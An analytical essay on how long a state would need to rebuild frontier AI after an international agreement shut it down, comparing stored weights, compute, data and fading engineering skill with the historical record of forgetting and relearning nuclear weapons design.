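# Algorithmic progress, stored model weights and the time needed to rebuild frontier AI under international limits

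## What it takes to rebuild a frontier AI system

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers have proposed that rival states limit such systems by treaty, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear arms. Many of the proposals would only slow the growth of AI, while others would hold it far below what is technically possible. An agreement could go as far as requiring parties to shut down systems that already work. As with disarmament, it would then matter how soon a party that changed its mind could get back what it gave up.

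Suppose two powers sign such an agreement. They switch off their best models and promise to train nothing above a fixed size. Five years later one of them wants its old capability back, perhaps because it suspects the other of cheating or because a new government thinks the deal was bad. It needs chips and the electricity to run them. It also needs either the old model, saved as a file, or the means to train a new one: code and methods, data, and people who can run the process. How long this takes depends on which of these survived the five years.

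### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, the network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Once training stops, the weights hold nearly everything the model can do. They are stored in a file that its owner can copy like any other.

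The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of building a frontier AI system into stages. Developers collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form the network can process. They then pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a broad range of information but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers make it useful by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding the outputs that people prefer, and training it on mathematics or programming tasks that a computer can grade. Post-training needs less computing than pre-training, but a lot of labour. Finally, engineers combine the model with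 ordinary software, such as a chat interface, filters, and tools for browsing the web.

The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the chips carry out. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about 10²⁷ for the biggest models of 2026. The arithmetic can be repeated using the H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a reference, which can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Assuming they run at 40 percent of their top speed, 200,000 H100s would carry out roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months.

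By the same calculation, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 200,000 such chips about 72 days. The largest known data centre, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, could in principle finish it in ten days. With 5,000 chips, the run would take nearly eight years.

No developer would choose an eight-year training run. Epoch AI has calculated that training for longer than about nine months is not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later, with better chips and methods, overtakes the one who started early. This assumes that methods keep improving about threefold a year and chips about 1.35-fold. If an agreement froze both, a slow run on a few hidden chips would make more sense than it does now, but it would still take eight years. However, if better methods had meanwhile cut the compute needed for the old capability to a tenth, the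 same 5,000 chips would need less than ten months.

Running a finished model is called inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total across all answers is large. Epoch AI, working from press reports of figures shown to investors, estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing for inference in 2024, against $5 billion for research and training. Most of the inference spending comes from serving a great many customers, so a government that wants a model for its own laboratories or armed forces could manage with far less compute for inference.

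### What the rebuilding state needs

Nothing else on the list works without chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. The agreement determines how much of this the state still has after five years. If the chips stayed in place while inspectors checked that they did only permitted work, such as running small models, the state can expel the inspectors and use the chips for the rebuild. If the parties scrapped their chips, the state has to find new ones, which could be the slowest part of the rebuild. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than twenty plants that fabricate the most advanced AI chips, few enough to monitor under a treaty.

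Rebuilding also requires buildings and power, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites faster cases, with about four months for the fastest frontier facility so far and twelve months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. The gigawatt figures probably overstate the time many rebuilding efforts would need, because smaller sites would be enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a large model released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s over 90 to 165 days. A state rebuilding a model of that size would need less than a fifth of a gigawatt.

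If even one copy of a model's weights survives, a state can skip training. It needs that copy, software that can still load it, and enough chips to run the model.

Rebuilding a system without its stored weights means training it again, so it matters how much of the original effort went into the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. At OpenAI in 2024, the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of spending on computing for research and development. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models that were never released. Developers spend this way because a large run is expensive and might not work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Anthropic researcher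 Sholto Douglas as saying, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing."

A state that recorded what worked can skip most of those experiments. Based on these shares, it would spend between a tenth and a quarter of the original computing bill if its notes were good enough to get the run right the first time, which is a big assumption. Companies that trail the leaders should save a similar proportion, since they can see which ideas worked. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found that MiniMax's higher share is consistent with it, but Z.ai's share is not. The evidence is largely inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

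Data gets less attention than chips, but replacing it takes work. Much of the raw material for pre-training is on the public internet, though the cleaned and sorted version belongs to the developer. Post-training uses scarcer material: people's ratings of answers, worked solutions, and reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of automatically graded tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. All of this can be stored on disks, and negotiators who ban stored weights may overlook it.

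Rebuilding a frontier system also takes skilled people. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and chips for half to two-thirds. Some of what the staff know is recorded in code, papers and the logs of old runs, but some is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. An example is judging which problems in a training run will resolve themselves and which will ruin it. After five years without a large run, some of these engineers have left the field and the others are out of practice.

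### Rebuild time

Rebuild time, also called reconstitution time, is the time from a decision to rebuild a given-up capability until a working system exists. The other side may not learn of that decision for months. The new system must be able to do the same things as the old one, but it need not have the same weights or even the same design. The term "reconstitution" comes from the debate on abolishing nuclear weapons. Ford (2010) recounts that Jonathan Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition* introduced the idea that states without nuclear weapons might still deter one another by their ability to make them again.

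Restoring a capability is therefore a different task from reaching one that nobody has had. The rebuilding state knows that its goal is attainable and roughly what it cost the last time, and it may have records of what failed. A laboratory at the frontier has none of this information, which is why it spends so much of its budget on experiments. The rebuilding state's goal is also fixed. Scher and Thiergart note that people use "frontier" both for the best models of the day and for any model above some level of danger. The two powers' old model may no longer be the best that anyone could build, but it is as dangerous as it was when they switched it off.

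The rebuild time matters because the other party needs time to respond to a violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause together, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The gap between the countries stays the same, but the rebuild time falls because Gan assumes that their stock of computing power doubles every six months. If inspectors take ten months to notice a violation, the leader has two months to react to one that begins on the first day. If the violation begins a year later, the follower passes the leader's frozen level before inspectors notice.

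These results come from a scenario that Gan himself calls illustrative, a pause in which neither side gives anything up. His example, Plan A, is a proposal for the same kind of pause by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Under it, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. IFP describes a July 2026 call in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, also concerned with the speed of growth, asked the US government for the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

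Deep restraint goes further than slowing the growth of AI capability. It is an agreement to give up existing capability or hold it far below what is technically possible. The line between the two is not always sharp. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses "capability restraint" for measures ranging from one company slowing down while it has a lead to an indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development. A pause that begins at the frontier can also become deep restraint if it lasts, because what is technically possible advances while the permitted level stays the same. Carlsmith worries that restraint can build up an "overhang" of unused progress, which then arrives in a society that has not adapted to it.

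### What happens to the ingredients while the limits last

In Gan's model, time runs out because computing power keeps growing. A strict agreement could stop that growth by closing chip plants or putting every new chip under inspection, but stopping people from finding better ways to use the chips they have would be much harder. Finke argues that even a cap on training compute below the sizes in common use does not halt progress, because training data and algorithms keep improving. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run take at least a hundred times as long as it otherwise would, which is about twenty years for the 72-day run above. If the compute needed for the same capability fell to a tenth, that run would take about two years.

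While the limits last, each ingredient may decay, keep, or become cheaper. Skill seems likely to decay, at least where people have no permitted work that exercises it. Weights, data and code should keep for as long as somebody copies them to new disks. Compute may become cheaper because better methods need fewer operations, and because each operation will cost less if chips keep improving. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar would buy about seven times as much performance after five years. An ingredient's decay matters little if the state can do without it. For example, a state hardly needs its pre-training team if it still has the old weights, but needs it badly if it has neither weights nor records.

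MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the know-how for designing nuclear weapons decays when nobody uses it, to the point where the weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. The claim to test is that AI differs because its methods keep improving and stored files do not decay, so the longer two powers hold to deep restraint on AI, the less time either would need to undo it.

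## Why nuclear weapons design might be forgotten

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it hasty to conclude that states can dismantle nuclear weapons but can never get rid of the knowledge of how to make them. That is the conventional view, and one group of prominent American scholars compared the discovery of these weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. In an article that is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi ask what kind of knowledge weapons designers have and what happens to it when the designers stop work.

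### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, such as equations, diagrams and computer programs. Anyone can store it, copy it and send it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and can't be passed on this way. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but could not explain, so parents show their children how and let them practice until they can do it.

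The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. As Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal in 2013, Polanyi's motive was partly political. He feared that governments would take over the planning of science, and argued that they could never possess a skill that was personal to the scientist. Historians and sociologists have since used the concept for other purposes. For example, it helps explain why physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often failed without someone from the Berkeley laboratory that invented it, even though the Berkeley group had published many papers on the machine.

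MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons design could be forgotten if it depends on tacit as well as explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge about nuclear weapons is so widely published that only a social catastrophe could destroy it, so if it were enough to make a weapon, the design would be very hard to forget. People lose tacit skills they do not practise, and newcomers learn them by working with someone who has them. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, these skills would be lost when they died. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that a pause of about two generations might be long enough.

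A later generation could still make the weapons, but it would have to work out the skill again, because the surviving documents never contained it. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason why this should be easier the second time. They mention archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. These archaeologists believe they have recovered the old skill, but they cannot be sure that they work the way Stone Age people did. A new weapons programme would similarly be reinventing the weapons more than copying them, and MacKenzie and Spinardi speak of uninvention in this qualified sense.

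### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly between 1989 and 1991, to find out whether designers depend on tacit knowledge. Most came from the two American design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. The interviewees included designers and computing specialists. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so they dealt with how designers work rather than the features of particular weapons.

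By then the designers relied heavily on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but the interviewees did not think these programs had captured most of the skill. The programs left out some of the physics and approximated the rest, and designers had to adjust them to fit the results of test explosions. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 percent of it. Even a successful test did not prove a model right, since a wrong model could still produce the right total. To make up for these limits, designers used what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes would matter. One of them had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic".

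New designers learned this judgement by working alongside senior ones. Interviewees thought that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy. The factories also depended on judgement, because no specification covered every detail. Production workers learned to fill the gaps, and designers at Livermore dealt with 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

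The interviewees may have had a motive to say that nothing can replace experience and testing, since the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and designers' jobs were at stake. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection and reply that the minority of staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computing specialists never claimed their programs were sufficient. This seems a fair answer, but nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and simpler ones may need less judgement.

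### Los Alamos and later programmes

The physicists who planned the first atomic bombs underestimated how much work they would take. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn, the first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the nuclear material was available. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from engineering problems that nobody had expected to be hard.

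A state rebuilding nuclear weapons would have records to work from, which Los Alamos lacked when it invented them. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked at how long later programmes took, including some that had documents or people from an earlier one.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier programme |
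| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Very little, from Soviet advisers |

The Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos. Even with his description of the bomb, the Soviet team had to repeat much of the American work. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work.

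Britain also had former members of its mission to Los Alamos, who compiled a working manual from memory and hoped it would spare them most of the American effort. In 1944 they had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons. But by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of whom worked on weapons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also cite Livermore, which opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Livermore was deliberately trying something new instead of copying. The first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against their argument.

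A larger problem is that the dates in the table do not separate design work from the production of nuclear material, a huge industrial job that each of these countries had to do for itself. Britain may have needed five years because skill is hard to transfer, or because it had to build reactors and find staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nobody can use these histories to work out how long a design takes. The move from atomic to hydrogen bombs also fits their pattern poorly, since three of the four countries that followed the United States made that move faster than the Americans had.

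### Their qualifications

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their conclusion partly because a state rebuilding nuclear weapons would know they are possible, so it could commit money with confidence and avoid some dead ends. The Soviet Union had only a modest research effort until 1945, when the American bombs proved that they could be built. Engineers in civil nuclear power and conventional weapons would also keep practising some of the skills a bomb programme needs. Finally, the programmes in the table all aimed at a modern arsenal, and a crude weapon might take much less skill. For these reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi do not think forgetting would be enough. States would also have to control nuclear material tightly and stop wanting the weapons.

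They gave less weight to the idea that a state could make up for missing skill by buying equipment, although companies now sell much of what Los Alamos had to invent. Iraq tried this from the mid-1970s. It had plenty of money, a thorough collection of published research and a lot of Western machinery, but had no weapon by 1991. One assessment blamed a lack of skilled people. However, Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and forced it onto a harder route to nuclear material, so this case, like the others, doesn't isolate the effect of missing skill.

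### Fogbank

A better test would be a country that made something, stopped for years, and then tried to make it again. The United States did this with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead used on submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American stockpile, needed new Fogbank to refurbish these warheads.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the weapons agency had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of how workers made it in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. The production plant had shut in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant was left.

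NNSA saw the danger in 2000. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 staff found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort, "Code Blue", did not fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million was spent on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute material, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay. The overrun was roughly 2 percent of the budget for the whole W76 programme, which was then about $3.1 billion.

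In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation republished as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe for Fogbank and said that any new production line for a complex material brings difficulties, but it accepted that retirements had made the job harder. The Center thought that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of technical expertise.

The dates give some support to both sides. NNSA had allowed two years for relearning. The new plant opened around spring 2006, and NNSA says it was producing Fogbank successfully by spring 2008. Relearning therefore took about as long as planned once the plant opened, and the plant's late opening accounts for most of the delay. GAO also noticed that the two delays were almost the same length. An organisation with good records and experienced staff would presumably not have needed two years, so knowledge had been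 lost, but an agency that still had a pilot plant and three working laboratories could recover it at a modest cost. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* takes the recovery as evidence that the existing stockpile programmes are good enough and the country does not need new warhead designs.

### The Nth Country Experiment

An American study from the 1960s is harder to reconcile with the idea that designers need an apprenticeship. Officials at the time worried about the "Nth country", the next country to get the bomb. In spring 1964 Livermore asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only published sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

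According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, told them afterwards that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the same size as the Hiroshima explosion. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the report drew so much attention when the government declassified it in 2003 because an official study had found that there were essentially no design secrets left.

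None of the three had been an apprentice to a weapons designer, and they believed they could have finished much sooner with an easier, less interesting approach. But Frank put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also had the laboratory's computers and two decades of published research that wartime Los Alamos had lacked. More importantly, nobody built the weapon. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and several hundred staff to make it.

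This helps explain why the early plans for Los Alamos went wrong. Oppenheimer thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and twenty years later three people more or less did, on paper. Most of what he underestimated was the practical work, which the Nth Country physicists didn't have to do. So if knowledge of nuclear weapons decays, the main risk is to the knowledge of how to make them, and the theory should survive in libraries. Fogbank fits this, since the trouble was in production.

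### Simulation, better tools and slower programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a ban on testing to erode knowledge even in countries that kept their weapons. Their precedent was a three-year halt to testing that began in 1958. Older staff told them that people had come to trust the computer programs more during those years, especially as senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, the laboratories found they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

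The United States stopped explosive testing again in 1992. Congress then required a stockpile stewardship programme to maintain the weapons without nuclear tests, and laboratories now rely on simulation, smaller experiments and inspection. Computer models seem to have replaced tests for some purposes. In 2000, according to GAO, the models at Los Alamos were too crude to show conclusively that a substitute for Fogbank would behave the same way. By 2007 they had improved enough for NNSA to start developing a substitute.

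This is only partial evidence about disuse, because the laboratories never closed and they work to pass on what they know. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), for example, filled an issue of its magazine with accounts of how it preserves and teaches weapons knowledge. The loss that MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted may still come, because a designer who was thirty in 1992 is now about sixty-four, and the last people with experience of full tests are only now reaching the end of their careers.

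Tools can also replace skill without anyone intending it. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, companies built the method into a machine that any laboratory could buy. Rebuilding could similarly become easier in some respects for a state under a disarmament treaty, even as its own experts forget, as long as other industries keep improving the tools.

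A document's usefulness also depends on who reads it. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that people from a similar technical background can use their tacit knowledge to fill the gaps in written instructions. British scientists could do this with their manual, at least in part. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan offered Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. How much skill a programme lacks therefore depends on who is rebuilding as well as on how long the pause has lasted.

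Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a determined state but does not stop it, and he calls it a "show slower". The state's programme will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. He thinks this delay is valuable because it gives other governments time to respond. Pakistan, for instance, reportedly received a bomb design from China in 1982 but still had to learn how to build the weapon, and Dennis thinks the design did little to speed up its programme.

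### From forgetting to unmaking

If forgetting only slows rearmament, a government that wants disarmament to last has to do more than wait for its weapons designers to retire. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, and argues that the more of this system a state "unmakes", the harder its disarmament is to reverse. Unmaking it includes letting tacit knowledge erode, changing how people think and talk about nuclear weapons, and setting up new forms of governance to manage the shutdown. This builds on MacKenzie and Spinardi's concession that loss of skill would have to go together with control of materials and a change in what states want.

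### How rebuild time should change

On MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, rebuild time should be shortest just after a state disarms, while its experts are still available and in practice. It should then grow as some experts leave and the rest lose their skills. Once nobody with experience remains, it should level off near or somewhat below the time a first-time inventor would need, because the state would still know that the weapons work and could read the published physics. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected that rebuilding would come to require considerable effort, even for a state with detailed records. They thought inspectors and intelligence agencies might then detect the effort before it succeeded, especially if the state also had to produce new nuclear material.

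The interviews and Fogbank provide reasonably good evidence that rebuild time grows, though Fogbank is a single material and relearning how to make it took only about two years. How fast rebuild time grows is unknown, because no state has given up nuclear weapons, waited a generation and then tried to make them again. The Soviet and British programmes are a poor substitute because they involved passing skill from one team to another rather than losing it over time.

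Forgetting could also cause only a limited delay. The United States tested a bomb three years after starting its project, with no earlier programme to learn from. A state that had forgotten everything except the published physics might do about as well if it spent as much, but most states would take longer.

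## Engineering know-how in large training runs and how fast it fades

The theory behind nuclear weapons survives in libraries, but people lose the practical skill of building them. Large AI training runs also depend on practical skill. The mathematics fits in a textbook, but engineers who have run large jobs know a great deal that they never publish. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an unusually frank account of training a small model called SmolLM3, opens with the complaint that research papers make training look straightforward because researchers write up what worked and leave out the mess.

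A conference listing, AI Council's *Model Systems*, advertises a talk on Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights. According to the listing, its developers trained it with "zero loss spikes", meaning no sudden jumps in its error, but had to make six changes at once when part of the model started to collapse in the middle of the run.

### What the engineers know

A run of 10²⁷ operations would take a single H100 about 40,000 years, so engineers split the work across many thousands of chips. They can give each group of chips a complete copy of the model and different training examples, divide the calculations within each layer among chips, or put different layers on different chips. Large runs usually combine these methods, and the best combination depends on how the chips are connected. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes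 a Meta cluster where a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building, so that only exchanges between copies have to travel between buildings.

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 384 H100s for about a month. Within hours of the launch, the run slowed sharply because the shared storage could not keep all 24 terabytes of training data ready. The engineers copied the data to each machine, but the slowdowns continued. They traced the problem to a data-loading program they had never used for such a long run. They replaced it with the loader from their previous model, which turned out to feed in the text in a poor order.

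After they fixed that, the run looked normal for two days. Then, about one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) into a run of eleven trillion, the model did worse on tests than a predecessor with roughly half as many weights. The engineers had given the same random starting values to all the chips that shared a layer, when each chip needed its own. They found the error within a day because they had already tested almost every other part of the setup, and they restarted the run from the beginning.

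Hardware failures are more routine. The chips in a training run work in step, so if one fails, the whole run goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, which it trained on about 1,000 chips over two months. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) counts 35 manual restarts during that run and more than 100 machines that staff had to cycle.

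Two years later Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), that run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and hardware caused 78 percent of them. The chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time training because Meta had by then written software that handled most restarts. According to Foreman, 99 percent of recoveries were automatic.

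Meta has since trained on more chips. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, yet 95 to 97 percent of the time went to training. At 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes. Restarting everything took ten minutes, which left 44 percent of the time for training. The engineers redesigned the system so that only the affected copy of the model restarts while the others keep training, which raised the share to 80 percent. A team that had only used 32,000 chips would have had little reason to solve this problem.

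In silent data corruption, a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, and the engineers used the weights' position in the model to find the faulty machine.

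Training can also go wrong when every chip works properly. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's error, which should fall smoothly. Marin, a project that develops AI models in public, published a step-by-step record of training a 32-billion-weight model whose loss kept spiking. Some people who followed the run told the team that it was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team limited the size of each adjustment to the weights, skipped suspicious steps, rebuilt part of the saved state and tried a different training algorithm, but none of these fixes worked for long.

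After 2.7 trillion tokens, the team instead changed the model's design by adding QK-Norm, a step that keeps some of the model's internal numbers in range. The spikes disappeared. Other laboratories had already reported that QK-Norm helps, but the team had left it out because an 8-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight trial had both been stable without it. Deciding which warning signs matter and which published advice applies to a given run seems close to what the weapons designers called judgement.

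### Predicting from small runs

Engineers try ideas on small models first and have to guess which results will carry over to larger ones. In Hugging Face's experience, engineers can safely drop a change that hurts a small model, but should test a promising one for longer before they trust it. The team ran more than 100 experiments for SmolLM3, which together with debugging took 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

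Parts of this skill are being written down as a method. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, worked out their recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to one with 32 billion. The larger model took about 56 days, including at least a day lost to instability, on up to 1,024 H100s, and would cost about $2.75 million at market rates. The team released the data, code, logs and checkpoints, so another group can follow the whole process.

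Marin's latest model is much larger, with 535 billion weights. The project used just over 1,000 small runs to choose the data mixture for its latest large run, as Held (2026) describes in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*. According to a Chinese press report, Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the team also trained four test models of increasing size, using about 1 percent of the compute of the final run. These exposed a numerical abnormality that might have ruined the large model, and the team corrected it before the launch.

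Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that an earlier run had finished within 1 percent of the loss the team had publicly predicted, and that the new run was going "almost boringly well". That is a big change from the 32-billion-weight run a year earlier. The new run completed pre-training on 5 November 2026, according to Dial (2026) in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. But Huxiu puts the model's training compute at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the largest known run used nearly 200 times as much. The fullest public records therefore cover runs far below the frontier, and the companies that train the biggest models keep most of their records private.

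### Organising the people

The teams that do this work can be small. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough chips could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, though later stages need more people. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws on private conversations with leaders of frontier laboratories, also recommends a small core team. Most of its other advice is about management, such as letting experiments decide what goes into the model, keeping senior staff from forcing in their own contributions, and expecting some runs to fail.

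A new government programme could read this advice and still get it wrong. Interconnects argues that Google needed several reorganisations before its teams worked well, and that Meta, despite having plenty of talent and chips, still seemed to be looking for the right culture. Hugging Face says that teams learn training by doing it, and that a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. If so, a team that trains nothing large for five years should fall behind, but this doesn't show how much skill it would lose.

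### How fast outsiders have rebuilt results

Reproductions by outsiders give some idea of how much unpublished know-how matters. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it shared only an outline of the design. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the team did not know AlphaFold 2's exact architecture or training innovations, which DeepMind published the same day RoseTTAFold appeared. RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 percent on a standard accuracy score, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. It also used about half the training compute, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from missing know-how.

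Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem step by step before they answer, spread faster. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, in September 2024. Several other laboratories had their own within months, and Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented the idea within about two weeks of the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with around a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

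Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone may download, took to match the first closed model of each era on a set of benchmarks. The open models took about 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software. They probably caught up this quickly partly because developers trained them on the outputs of the leading models. A state trying to rebuild frontier AI could not do that if everyone had switched those models off.

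None of these cases involved recovering know-how after years of disuse. The teams were already active, well equipped, and working in a field where people share information. Epoch AI lists gossip and job changes among the ways methods spread between companies, and a long halt would stop much of that exchange.

Marin's move into post-training is a little closer to a cold start. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, explains that the project concentrated on pre-training until 2026. It then had to build its own post-training software and data, because the open tools for reinforcement learning were immature and good public data was scarce. By the end of October it had released a model that was, by its own estimate, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. So a team experienced in pre-training learned post-training in under a year, to a respectable standard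 but well short of the best. It had help from an active research community, which a rebuilding state's engineers might not have.

### Why the skill fades

The most obvious cause of lost know-how is that people leave. Interconnects notes that the best employees inevitably hold much of the know-how, and no company can make them stay in a field with no large runs. The nuclear laboratories had the same problem, probably a worse one, because weapons designers took so long to train. AI engineers seem to learn faster. Hall recounts that Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year, and by then had started its largest run. This may be partly because AI engineers get better feedback. A weapons designer had to wait for a test explosion, while an AI engineer can run dozens of small experiments in a week and see the loss at every step.

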